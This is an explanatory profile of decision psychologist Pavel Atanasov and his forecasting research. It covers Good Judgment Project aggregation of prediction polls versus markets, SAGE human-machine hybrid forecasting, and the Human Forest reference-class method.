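# Pavel Atanasov: Career and Forecasting Research

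## Who is Pavel Atanasov, and what does he do now?

Pavel Atanasov is a decision psychologist who studies how to get useful probability forecasts from people, how to combine them, and how to identify good forecasters. He is an assistant professor of decision sciences at IE University in Spain. Students of forecasting know his work mainly through the Good Judgment Project (GJP), a University of Pennsylvania team that he joined as a postdoctoral scholar. The team won a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA from 2011 to 2015, in which people gave probabilities for future events and were scored once the outcomes were known. Atanasov later co-founded Pytho, a small forecasting research firm, with Regina Joseph. He also writes for general readers, for example in the *Scientific American* article *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*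 (Atanasov, 2020).

### Education and early research

The dates of his career come from his IE University faculty page, *Pavel Atanasov*. He earned a bachelor's degree in psychology and economics at Franklin & Marshall College in 2005, then spent two years as a senior analyst at Analysis Group, an economic consulting firm. He then earned an MA in 2008 and a PhD in 2012 at the University of Pennsylvania, both in psychology and decision processes.

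His dissertation was about whether people take the same risks when somebody else will live with the result, not about forecasting. Doctors, fund managers and parents face this question all the time. The dissertation's title is "A Comparison of Risk Preferences in Choices for Self and Others", according to *Ph.D. Recipients*, his University of Pennsylvania department's list of doctorates. Neither that list nor his faculty page includes a supervisor's name.

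Atanasov took up the same question in a meta-analysis. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted its abstract in *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021). He pooled 28 effects from 18 studies with 4,784 participants and found that people chose slightly more cautiously for others than for themselves, by 0.15 standard deviations. The gap was 0.33 standard deviations when a loss was possible, but not significant when the choice involved only gains. He proposed that people choosing for others care much more about avoiding blame for a loss than about earning credit for a gain.

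There is weaker evidence for the second half of Atanasov's explanation, that the relationship between chooser and recipient also matters. The gap was larger (0.33 against 0.11) when the two had a reciprocal relationship, but only six effects came from such pairs, and the test for a difference between the two groups gave a p-value of 0.155. The abstract calls this "marginally significant", although it is well above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

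It is also doubtful that people are generally more careful when they choose for others. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others*, pooled 78 effects from 49 studies and found no general difference between choices for oneself and choices for others. They did find that the result depended on the domain of the decision and on how the experimenters framed it.

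In *Comparing physicians personal prevention practices and their recommendations to patients* (2015), Atanasov, Anderson and colleagues studied what doctors had actually done, whereas most of the evidence in this area comes from hypothetical choices. They surveyed 135 female obstetricians and gynecologists in the United States, 54% of those they approached, about their own breast screening and their advice to patients. Of these doctors, 86% recommended mammograms and 81% had had one in the past five years. The gap of about seven doctors was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

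The difference appeared only among doctors in their forties, of whom 91% recommended the scan and 82% had had one. Only 18% of them had a scan every year, compared with 48% of doctors over fifty. Slightly more doctors practised breast self-examination (98%) than recommended it (93%).

The mammogram result could reflect defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests partly to protect themselves from blame. That would fit the blame-avoidance theory. But it may also be that busy people fail to follow advice they believe in. A survey that compares advice with past behaviour can't easily separate the two explanations. It did find that doctors who had had a mammogram had about 15 times the odds of recommending one, compared with doctors who hadn't.

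His earliest paper with Jason Dana, who taught psychology at Pennsylvania from 2006 to 2013, was *Leveling the playing field* (Atanasov and Dana, 2011), a study of cheating. Pairs of participants took a short multiple-choice test, and the better score earned more money. The participants then learned the scores and reported them, which gave them a chance to lie. The experimenters varied whether participants reported their own score or their opponent's, and whether one or both players in a pair could misreport.

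People reported their opponent's score more honestly than their own. But when the opponent could also lie, they were more likely to cheat by the maximum amount, and whose score they reported no longer made a significant difference. Many people seem to cheat as much as they can once they feel exposed to someone else's cheating, even if they strongly disapprove of cheating. The finding has some bearing on the design of competitions, including forecasting competitions, because it suggests that honesty depends partly on whether players trust that the rules will keep everyone else from cheating.

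### From Pennsylvania to IE University

Atanasov moved into forecasting straight after his doctorate. He was a postdoctoral scholar at the GJP from 2012 to 2015, working under the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, according to the notes to his interview on the podcast GGWP. His faculty page lists him at Pytho from 2016 to 2023, and as co-principal investigator of the firm's Human Forest project from 2019. He has also consulted for companies in technology, financial technology and the life sciences.

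Atanasov's faculty page lists his IE post as "2023 - Present", which is the best available evidence of where he works in late 2026. The page is undated, so it might not show a very recent promotion or move. It lists him in the university's Operations and Technology area, with courses in business statistics, analytics and quantitative methods. His IE University entry in the research repository lists his school as IE Business School and his department as Operations and Business Analytics.

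It is less clear whether he still has a role at Pytho. By the university's dates, he left the firm in 2023. But SSRN, a website for working papers, lists his affiliation as "IE University; Pytho LLC" on Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). The paper dates from January 2022, before the university says he started at IE. Neither page explains the mismatch.

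Atanasov has continued to do some work outside forecasting. Dana's curriculum vitae (2025) lists four joint papers with him. The most recent, written with Bouke Klein Teeselink and published in *The Economic Journal* in 2024, is about the American game show *The Price Is Right*. They used the show to study whether people treat men and women differently because they prefer one group, which economists call a taste, or because they believe something about the groups that makes treating them differently advantageous. This is hard to determine with ordinary data.

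They studied the show's One Bid game, in which contestants take turns guessing the price of an item, and the closest guess that does not go over the price wins. This gives the last bidder a large advantage. Suppose the earlier bids are $600, $800 and $1,000, and the last bidder thinks the item costs about $850. A bid of $850 wins if the price is anywhere from $850 to $999. A bid of $801 wins in all of those cases and also if the price is between $801 and $849. It also leaves the player who bid $800 with almost no chance. A last bidder who plays well will therefore often "cut off" an opponent by bidding one dollar more, and the choice of opponent is the interesting part.

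Atanasov, Dana and Klein Teeselink found that last bidders were significantly more likely to cut off someone of the opposite gender by bidding just above them. A man might do this to a woman because he would rather see a man win, or because he thinks women know more about prices and so expects to profit by bidding just above her. The researchers concluded that favouritism towards one's own gender explained the pattern, and that a belief in higher profits did not. The game show is a useful setting because the stakes are high and the rules are the same every time, but contestants are not a random sample of the public, and few decisions at work are much like this one.

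### The basic concepts of forecasting research

Almost all the other important work in his career concerns forecasting, a field with a few terms of its own. A question in a forecasting tournament might be whether a certain central bank will cut interest rates before the end of June. There are two common ways to get a probability from a crowd.

One is a prediction market, where traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if the bank cuts rates and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 80 cents can be read as an 80% chance of a cut. A trader who believes the true chance is 90% expects to make 10 cents on each contract, so she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. The price combines the traders' opinions without anyone having to calculate it, although those who stake more money have more influence.

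The other is a prediction poll, in which forecasters state their probabilities. Unlike respondents in an opinion poll, they say what they think will happen rather than what they want. They can change their numbers whenever news arrives, and the organisers score them for accuracy.

The organisers of a poll have to combine many forecasts into one, which is called aggregation. The simplest method is to average them. More complex formulas give extra weight to recent forecasts or to people with good records, and some then move the result further from 50%.

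Researchers usually compare the accuracy of these methods using the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

There are two versions of the score. Some researchers add up the squared gaps for every possible answer, including "no". A forecaster who gives 80% to "yes" has also given 20% to "no", so if the event happens the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. For yes-or-no questions, this version is always double the other and runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. A score of 0.30 is therefore worse than a coin-flip forecast on the 0-to-1 scale but much better than one on the 0-to-2 scale.

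| Forecast | Outcome | Score, 0 to 1 scale | Score, 0 to 2 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Event happens | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 80% | Event does not happen | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 50% | Either | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Squaring the gap has two useful consequences. The first is that an average forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, and it scores better whenever the forecasters disagree. Suppose one forecaster says 90%, another says 50%, and the event happens. On the 0 to 1 scale, they score 0.01 and 0.25, which averages to 0.13. Their average forecast, 70%, scores 0.09.

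The other consequence is that honesty pays. If a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is q but reports p, the score she should expect on the 0 to 1 scale is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change the last term, which reflects how uncertain the event is. The term (p − q)² is zero only when she reports her true belief, so overstating or understating her confidence worsens her score on average.

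The same formula shows why it is hard to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. Suppose each event in a series of unrelated events has a true chance of 80%. A forecaster who always says 80% can expect an average score of 0.16, and one who always says 70% can expect 0.17. The worse forecaster gets the better score when an event doesn't happen, which is about one time in five. It would take about 250 questions for the better forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard error.

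## What did he do on the Good Judgment Project?

Atanasov's main contribution to the Good Judgment Project was an experiment on whether a crowd predicts better by trading or by stating probabilities. The project was the winning team among five university-based teams in Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a forecasting programme the US government funded through IARPA. It takes hundreds of questions to tell skill from luck. Over four years, the teams made forecasts on 500 questions about world events, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

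### The tournament and the team

Each ACE team recruited its own forecasters and chose its own methods. According to a US government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, each team sent its probabilities to an independent evaluator every day for scoring. The teams had to beat the plain average of a group of forecasters, and IARPA wanted them to improve on it by more than 50%.

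The GJP beat the benchmark by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to a statement quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. After two years, its improvement was greater than the other four teams' combined. IARPA's *Our Programs* calls the GJP the "clear winner".

The reasons for the GJP's win are less clear. Four of the five teams had trouble recruiting and keeping enough forecasters, so part of the GJP's lead may have come from having a larger and keener crowd. In *Forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) credited training, teams and markets that rewarded careful thinking, elite groups of "superforecasters" (the top 2% or so), and better aggregation formulas. The GJP used all of these at once, so a contest between universities can't separate their effects. The GJP also ran randomised experiments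 among its own forecasters, which can show how much each method helped.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reported two years of these experiments, covering 199 questions. A 45-minute lesson in probability improved accuracy for the rest of the season, and people in teams did better than people working alone. In the second year, untrained individuals averaged a Brier score of 0.46 (on the 0 to 2 scale) in the first week of a question, untrained team members 0.38 and superforecasters 0.25. The superforecasters worked in elite teams, but their score doesn't show how much those teams helped, because the researchers had no comparison group of equally good forecasters who stayed in ordinary teams.

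Atanasov is one of the paper's 13 authors. Mellers and Tetlock developed the idea and the design. The paper credits every author except Tetlock with testing, data collection, model building and analysis, so Atanasov's individual share of that work is hard to determine. His role in the comparison of markets and polls is much clearer, since he was the lead author.

### Markets against polls

According to economic theory, the price in an efficient market already reflects everything the traders know, so asking them for their opinions should add nothing.

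Atanasov and six co-authors, including Mellers, Tetlock and Ungar, tested this in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a prediction market or a prediction poll and collected forecasts on 261 events over two ten-month seasons. Poll forecasters worked alone or in teams of up to 15. The researchers ranked poll forecasters by Brier score and traders by earnings. They had moved the superforecasters to a separate group, so the results come from ordinary participants.

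The market was a continuous double auction. Traders post the prices at which they will buy or sell, and a trade happens when a buyer and a seller agree. Suppose the highest offer to buy is 55 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 62 cents. Nothing happens until someone accepts one of those prices or makes a better offer. If the last trade was at 58 cents, a researcher who uses the last price as the forecast will record 58%, even if that trade is a week old.

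In both seasons, the market was more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. The team polls beat the market only after the researchers adjusted the forecasts statistically. Their advantage was largest early in long-running questions. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov put the overall reduction in error at 10 to 20%.

### How the adjustments work

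The researchers made three adjustments. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) give the settings they used to apply the method to a later season, which make the method easy to follow.

The first adjustment is temporal decay, which reduces the influence of old forecasts. A question might stay open for three months, and many people never update their answers. Dana and his co-authors kept only the most recent 20% of forecasts at any time.

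The researchers next weighted forecasters by past performance. They gave each person a rating from 0.1 (worst) to 1 (best), based on the questions that had already closed. They then raised the rating to the fourth power, so a forecaster rated 0.5 got one-sixteenth, rather than half, the weight of a forecaster rated 1. Atanasov wrote in Scientific American that a record of about twenty questions was enough to be useful. That is far fewer than the 250 needed to distinguish the two forecasters in the earlier example, but weights can improve the average without being accurate for every individual.

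The last step is recalibration, which here means pushing the combined forecast away from 50%. Researchers call this extremizing. If p is the weighted average, the new forecast is

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), with a = 2.

This squares the odds, so a forecast of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, becomes 9 to 1, or 90%.

There are two good reasons to make a combined forecast more confident than the individual forecasts behind it. First, random error tends to pull individual answers towards the middle of the scale, because someone who should say 98% has much more room to err downwards than upwards. Second, forecasters have different pieces of evidence. If five people each say 70% for a different reason, somebody who knew all five reasons should probably be more confident than any of them.

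In an invented example, fifteen people forecast whether a minister will resign. Twelve of them said 40% weeks ago. After a scandal, the other three say 80%, 70% and 50%. Their skill ratings are 1, 0.8 and 0.5, respectively.

- The simple average of all fifteen forecasts is 45%.
- Keeping the latest 20% leaves the three recent forecasts, which average 67%.
- Weighting those three by skill gives 76%.
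- Extremizing raises the forecast to 91%.

If the minister resigns, the Brier score on the 0 to 2 scale improves from 0.60 for the simple average to 0.02 for the final forecast, but if she stays, it worsens from 0.41 to 1.65. The method improves accuracy only if the recent forecasts and the track records are informative, so it needs testing on many questions.

The polls got statistical help that the market didn't, but a market already gives good traders more weight, because they accumulate money and can place larger bets. Atanasov argued that this works less well than it should, because traders have to judge when they know more than the others. In the polls, people who considered themselves experts on a topic weren't reliably more accurate than people who gave themselves modest ratings. In follow-up work, he also found that traders often misjudged when to bet a lot and when to bet a little.

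A bigger problem is that the winning forecasts came from teams, whose members could share information and discuss their reasons. Some of their advantage may have come from talking to each other, so the experiment doesn't show that stating a probability is better in itself than trading on it.

The choice of aggregation method also matters for the GJP's most famous claim. Penn Today's report that superforecasters beat the US intelligence community by about 30% is misleading. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a forum post by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb, explains why. The underlying study compared a prediction market for intelligence analysts with the GJP's most accurate aggregation method, which weighted and extremized forecasts from thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters.

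The GJP's forecasters and the analysts did about equally well when both groups' forecasts came from prediction markets. The simple average of the GJP's forecasts was notably less accurate than the analysts' market. So the 30% difference seems to reflect how the forecasts were combined at least as much as who made them. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has since said it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

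### Asking traders what they believe

The 2019 study removed the problem of teams by getting both kinds of forecast from the same people. In the tournament's third year, the GJP randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a market. Traders had to state the probability of the event before confirming each order. The researchers could then compare the market price with an aggregate of the traders' stated probabilities, using 113 yes-or-no questions and about 37,000 completed orders. They had set the aggregation formula in advance, using data from other forecasters in an earlier year.

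| Forecast | Mean Brier score (0 to 2 scale) |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Latest 20% of beliefs only | 0.249 |
| With weights for past accuracy added | 0.217 |
| With extremizing added | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of market price and fully adjusted beliefs | 0.210 |

Almost all of the improvement came from discarding old forecasts and giving more weight to forecasters with good records. Extremizing contributed only 0.007, and when the researchers applied it to the market price, it didn't help.

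The final advantage over the market was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Dana and colleagues describe it as a 12% reduction in the Brier score, but going from 0.227 to 0.210 is a reduction of between 7% and 8%. They also compare the advantage to assigning 67.6% to the correct answer instead of 66.3%.

Their stronger result is that the average of the price and the adjusted beliefs scored significantly better than the price alone (p = 0.004), and it scored better on 85% of the questions. The traders evidently knew things that their trades hadn't put into the price. The average scored no better overall than the adjusted beliefs alone, but it beat the market more consistently.

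Stated beliefs were most useful early on. In the first half of the time a question was open, they scored 0.232 and the market 0.271 (lower is better). In the second half, the market was slightly better, scoring 0.185 to the beliefs' 0.191. Beliefs also did relatively well when there was a wide gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, a sign that few people were trading. The paper's regression implies that with no gap, the market becomes more accurate than beliefs three months before the outcome. With a gap of ten cents, the market becomes more accurate only about seven weeks before the outcome.

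The researchers found no technical explanation for the polls' edge. The polls might have benefited from including beliefs attached to offers that no one accepted, which aren't reflected in the price, but including those beliefs didn't improve accuracy. The market's early weakness came mainly from prices being worse than the polls at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't, rather than from prices being too high or too low across the board.

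I expect a sceptical economist would point out that the traders could see the market price before they stated their beliefs. This was deliberate, because it gave both methods the same information. But it means the "poll" drew on the market's forecast, so the study doesn't show whether a poll would do as well without a market. Atanasov returned to the comparison in *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), which covered markets, polls and elite forecasters.

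### Do the results apply to real-money markets?

The GJP's traders competed for places on a leaderboard and the chance to become superforecasters, not for money. In the 2019 study, anyone who traded on at least 25 events received a $250 gift card, regardless of how well they traded. The market was also small, and its ten most active members placed about a third of all orders. Kalshi and Polymarket, the best-known public platforms, now handle billions of dollars in trades every month, according to an article in Asterisk (2026).

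Atanasov acknowledged in Scientific American that large real-money incentives and thousands of traders might have changed the result. Older evidence on whether real money improves accuracy is inconclusive. Two studies found that real-money and play-money markets were about equally accurate at predicting American football and European soccer. A third found the same for sports, but real money did better on other events, which are closer to what the GJP asked about.

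Using real money can also make a market's forecasts less accurate. Dana and his co-authors cite evidence that busy real-money markets sometimes attract naive traders, who push prices away from their proper level. A bet on a distant event also ties up cash. If a contract is certain to pay $1 in a year and interest rates are 5%, a buyer should pay only about 95 cents for it, unless the platform pays interest on her stake. This discount would make the market's forecasts worst on long questions, where the GJP's polls already had their biggest advantage.

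Which price researchers use also matters. The 2019 study used the last trade of the day. People who study today's platforms usually use the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell, which can move even when nobody trades. Using the midpoint might have helped the GJP's market on questions with little trading, where it did badly.

The most relevant recent data come from the Asterisk article, which examined 6,797 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that its author considered potentially useful, leaving out sports, cryptocurrency prices and entertainment. He runs a company that provides AI forecasts and so competes with these markets. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but he found no significant relationship among shorter ones. This suggests that money may reduce the polls' advantage on long questions, although heavily traded questions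 may also be easier or get more news coverage.

Most direct comparisons of today's markets with other methods come from companies that have something to sell. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared the company's superforecasters with Polymarket on the decisions of four central banks. The superforecasters had a better average Brier score, 0.135 to Polymarket's 0.159, and were ahead on 76% of days. The sample's 1,756 daily forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because forecasts of the same meeting on successive days are nearly the same. The test also compares a select group with a market that anyone can join, so it is better evidence for the value of choosing good forecasters than for the value of polls.

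*Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (2026), by Emile Servan-Schreiber, a co-author of the 2017 experiment, compares prediction markets with one another. It covers 1,141 markets and about a million trades on the Hypermind platform over 12 years. If it is right, a market doesn't need billions of dollars to match the big platforms' accuracy. But the platforms' questions differ, and some are much easier than others, so the claim is difficult to check.

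I think the GJP's findings apply best to markets with few traders, such as those inside companies and government agencies. Dana and his co-authors suggest that firms may do better to poll their staff and put more effort into combining the answers. The findings may also apply to little-traded markets on the large platforms. Kalshi's early markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations averaged only $8,000 in trades. One of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of December 2021, a week before the Omicron variant hit. Cases did exceed that number.

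## What did he and Regina Joseph build at Pytho?

Atanasov and Regina Joseph founded Pytho, a firm that studies forecasting and trains people to do it better. Their best-known work there tried to combine human judgment with data. They contributed to SAGE, a large government-funded system that mixed human and machine forecasts, and invented Human Forest, a way of forecasting from past cases.

MapQuest lists Pytho as a Brooklyn company. Its founding year is uncertain. Atanasov's faculty page has him there from 2016. *Regina Joseph*, a speaker biography from the European civic-education network NECE, dates the work of her two consultancies, Pytho in the United States and Sibylink in Europe, from 2014, but that date may refer only to Sibylink.

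Joseph came to forecasting from the media business. In 1994 she created Blender, which the biography calls the world's first digital magazine, and she later held senior posts at companies including Sony. She was also a research fellow at the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank, and is a superforecaster. At Pytho, Atanasov was the experimental psychologist, and Joseph brought experience of teaching and of working with government clients. The biography lists the clients of Pytho and Sibylink together, and they include the US Marine Corps and the Dutch foreign ministry. In 2022 she developed the training for INFER, the US government's forecasting platform.

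Two US government agencies, IARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), funded much of the research. Both made their main awards to universities, and the award records don't show how much reached Pytho. It is unclear whether the firm is still active. It received a patent in January 2023, and a paper from that March described Atanasov as its co-founder, but there is little sign of new projects after that.

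### SAGE: people and models on the same questions

After the ACE tournament, IARPA started the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to find out whether machines could improve on a well-run crowd. *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (Mesch, 2020), the University of Southern California's own account, reports that in 2017 the university's Information Sciences Institute won a four-year, multimillion-dollar grant to take part. The institute's system was SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events).

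The main test ran from April to November 2019 and covered 398 questions on subjects such as elections, oil prices, flu cases and earthquakes. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes the set-up. A contractor recruited the forecasters through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and paid them $20 a week for at least five forecasts. SAGE had 547 of them, and another 538 people from the same pool formed a control group on a separate platform without charts or machine forecasts.

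A SAGE forecaster opened a question, read the rules for settling it, and moved sliders to divide 100% among the possible answers. Forecasters were randomly assigned to three groups. The first saw a chart of past data, the second saw the chart and a machine forecast, and the third could also change the model's settings and the range of data the model used. Only 177 questions had charts and machine forecasts, because the rest lacked suitable historical data.

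The model on display was usually ARIMA, a standard statistical method that projects a series of numbers using only its own past values and past errors. If the question is about next month's oil price, ARIMA uses earlier prices and does not account for a pipeline explosion that morning.

### How SAGE combined the forecasts

SAGE's formula for combining the human forecasts was derived from the one Atanasov had worked on at the Good Judgment Project. It kept the latest 40% of forecasts instead of 20% and extremized the result only slightly. It gave more weight to people who had good records, those who updated often in small steps, and those who wrote longer, better-sourced explanations.

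SAGE then included the machine forecast in the average, weighting it like a group of people. In the most accurate version, a model's forecast had the weight of eight forecasters of average skill on questions with a data series, and of four on other questions, where the models were cruder.

Suppose the model gives an event a 30% chance and the human forecasters, all of average skill, give it 60%. If only two people have answered, the combined forecast is (2 × 60 + 8 × 30) / 10 = 36%. If forty have answered, it is 55%. The model therefore matters most on questions that few people have answered.

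### Did the machines help?

SAGE's best official entry had a Brier score of 0.307 (on the 0 to 2 scale), about 10% lower than the 0.340 for the best entry based on the control group. Mesch also reports that SAGE beat two competing systems in 2019.

But the comparison with the control group doesn't isolate the effect of the machines, because SAGE's best entry used the control group's human forecasts as well as its own. It drew on 1,085 people, compared with 538 for the control entry. Benjamin and colleagues later calculated that applying SAGE's formula to the control group's forecasts would have produced about 31% of SAGE's advantage. Adding SAGE's own forecasters raised that to 97%, and including the machine forecasts in the final average added only the last 3%.

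The models could still have helped indirectly, since about two-thirds of SAGE's forecasters were in groups that could see their predictions. On questions where the strongest model was available, combined forecasts from people with access to model predictions scored 6% better than those from people without access. Adding the model's predictions to the average improved scores by another 2 to 3%. None of these individual effects was statistically significant.

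The results for individuals are less favorable to SAGE. The researchers adjusted the scores in this table for each question's difficulty, so zero is average and lower is better.

| Group | Mean score | Median score | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: no charts or models | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Charts | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Charts and a machine forecast | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
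| Charts and adjustable models | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The control group had the best mean and median scores. The groups with machine forecasts did better only at the 25th percentile. Benjamin and colleagues take this as evidence that models help skilled forecasters but not average ones. That may be right, since it takes some skill to know when a model has missed something. But scores were also most spread out in the group that saw a fixed machine forecast, and bolder forecasts would produce the same pattern, with more excellent scores and more terrible ones. The adjustable models were somewhat disappointing because people rarely used the controls.

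On their own, the two main models beat the average person but fell slightly short of the best combination of human forecasts. Their errors were quite different from the crowd's. Across questions, the correlation between the better model's scores and the crowd's was only 0.3. This is a good reason to combine model and human forecasts, since a forecast that fails on different questions can be useful even if it isn't better overall.

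Bad data caused many of the models' worst forecasts. Some official sources revise their old figures when they publish new ones, so a model could be using outdated numbers. The team had tried to cover as many questions as possible and concluded that it should have covered fewer and checked the data more carefully. Simple models also did better than complex ones, partly because there were few resolved questions to learn from early in the season.

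SAGE's more practical benefit may be that it saves labour. When the researchers deleted forecasters at random to imitate a crowd spread over more questions, accuracy fell less if the average included a model. In a separate simulation without models, they dropped the weakest forecasters as results came in and capped the number of forecasts on popular questions. The average score improved from 0.397 to 0.375 with only 38% of the forecasts. An agency with thousands of questions and a limited budget would probably care more about saving labour than about a small gain in accuracy.

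### What Atanasov and Joseph contributed to SAGE

The SAGE paper has 29 authors and doesn't list who did what. The clearest contribution from the Pytho founders is the training, for which the paper cites a 2019 paper by Joseph and Atanasov. The training was a cartoon story, about half an hour long, that taught probability, how each model worked, and how to avoid trusting a model too much or too little.

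Forecasters who took the half-hour training were later more accurate, by 0.56 standard deviations, than those who had read popular articles about forecasting instead. This is a large effect for such a short training. The researchers also compared the groups' earlier forecasts to make sure that the trained group hadn't started out better. People who saw an animated version of the training did better than people who saw a static one.

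Besides the earlier work behind SAGE's formula, Atanasov co-wrote a paper on using a neural network to combine the forecasts. The University of Southern California led SAGE, and specialists from several other universities worked on the models, the website and the analysis, so it was not a Pytho product.

### When experts forecast clinical trials

Most of SAGE's questions had no data series for a model to extend. Clinical trials pose a similar problem because each one tests a particular treatment on particular patients and reports its main result only once. Medical experts are the obvious people to ask for forecasts.

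Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response*, tested crowd prediction with 71 neurology experts. The researchers chose three large randomised trials that were due to close within six months, one each in stroke, multiple sclerosis and ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The experts predicted the main result for patients on the treatment and on the placebo. The researchers then averaged these predictions and compared them with the output of an algorithm designed to make noncommittal predictions.

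They used an ordered version of the Brier score, which penalises near misses less than distant ones. If the true answer is "10 to 20% of patients improved", a forecaster who favoured 20 to 30% is penalised less than one who favoured 80 to 90%.

| Trial | Experts' combined score | Noncommittal algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0.340 | 0.185 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 0.107 | 0.098 |
| ALS | 0.090 | 0.090 |

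The experts did much worse than the algorithm on stroke and no better on the other two. Only 18% of them showed more skill than the algorithm. They were also overconfident. Each expert's forecast implied a range that should have had a 95% chance of containing the true result, but the range contained it for only 44% of the experts. Investigators who worked on the trials were about as accurate as outsiders.

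Three trials are too few to conclude that neurologists can't forecast. One surprising result can make everyone in a field wrong at once, so seventy-one opinions aren't seventy-one separate tests. But the study gives a reason to doubt that averaging experts' guesses is enough, even when they know the subject well.

### How Human Forest works

Human Forest starts from the record of earlier cases instead of the expert's impression of the current one. Psychologists call this taking the outside view. Someone estimating how long a kitchen renovation will take could study the plans or find out how long other people's renovations took. The second approach tends to be more accurate, but she has to decide which renovations count as similar, and no formula settles that choice. This is called the reference class problem.

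Atanasov and Joseph's solution is to let many people choose which past cases to use. A forecaster reads a question and filters a database of past cases. The system returns the share of matching cases in which the event happened. She can add her own estimate and reasons, and the system combines her input with other people's.

In an example with invented numbers, three forecasters search the same database to predict whether a new cancer drug will advance from a phase 2 trial, a mid-sized test of whether it works, to a larger phase 3 trial.

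| Forecaster | Reference class | Past trials | Advanced | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | All cancer drugs | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Ben | Cancer drugs from large companies | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| Chloe | Cancer drugs of the same type, for patients with a certain mutation | 20 | 11 | 55% |

The simple average is 42%. Chloe's cases look most like the new drug, but there are only 20 of them, so her figure has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Ana's standard error is about 2 points, but many of her 400 trials may have little to do with this drug. The table alone doesn't show who chose better. Averaging avoids picking one of them, and a more elaborate formula could give extra weight to forecasters whose past choices had worked well.

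The name is a play on "random forest", a common machine-learning method that averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. To grow each tree, the algorithm takes a random sample of past cases and splits it in two, then keeps splitting the resulting groups until they are small. At each split, it considers only a random selection of features, so that the trees differ, and uses the one that best separates cases where the event happened from cases where it didn't. Each tree sorts a new case into one of the small groups, and its prediction is how often the event happened in that group.

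Ana, Ben and Chloe do roughly what the trees do. They each divide up the past cases, calculate a frequency and contribute it to an average. But they choose the divisions based on what they know, while the algorithm learns them from the data.

An algorithm with few cases to learn from can treat a coincidence as a pattern, and it can't account for a rule change that regulators made last month. People can know about the change, but they may pick a reference class because it supports the answer they already prefer, and they can't check thousands of possible splits. Both methods fail if the future is unlike anything in the database.

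### The money, the patent and the COVID-19 tournament

NSF supported Human Forest with two awards to American University in Washington. The larger, for $291,221, ran from August 2020 to February 2022, according to the grants database Grantome. It paid for experiments on cancer treatments that would compare Human Forest with random forests, test a mixture of the two, and compare subject experts with generalists.

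Atanasov and Joseph also sought patents. They filed the US application in July 2020, and Pytho received the patent on 10 January 2023, as Justia's *Patents Assigned to Pytho, LLC* shows.

The European Patent Office's *Systems and Methods for Multi-Source Reference Class Identification, Base Rate Calculation* (2022) also lists a European application, but no European grant. A patent means an examiner accepted the method as new, but it isn't evidence that the method forecasts well.

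The other NSF award, for $200,000, paid for a forecasting tournament on COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, led by Sauleh Siddiqui of American University. Pandemic PACT's *Time-Sensitive Human Forest and Model Forecasts for COVID-19 Vaccine and Treatment Trials* describes the plan. Anyone could sign up. Participants would complete surveys and forecasting training, then spend several months predicting whether and when particular trials would move to the next phase, with regular feedback on their accuracy. The researchers would compare these forecasts with those of machine-learning models and try combining the two.

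In 2020 it mattered a great deal whether a vaccine would arrive in 9 months or 18. Timing was the difficult part to forecast because a database of past trials always includes some that are still running. Suppose 100 trials have started and 20 advance within a year. Of the other 80, 30 started too recently to have been followed for more than a year. Of the remaining 50, 10 advance in the second year. Dividing the 30 successes by all 100 trials gives a two-year rate of 30%, which is too low because it treats the 30 recent trials as failures.

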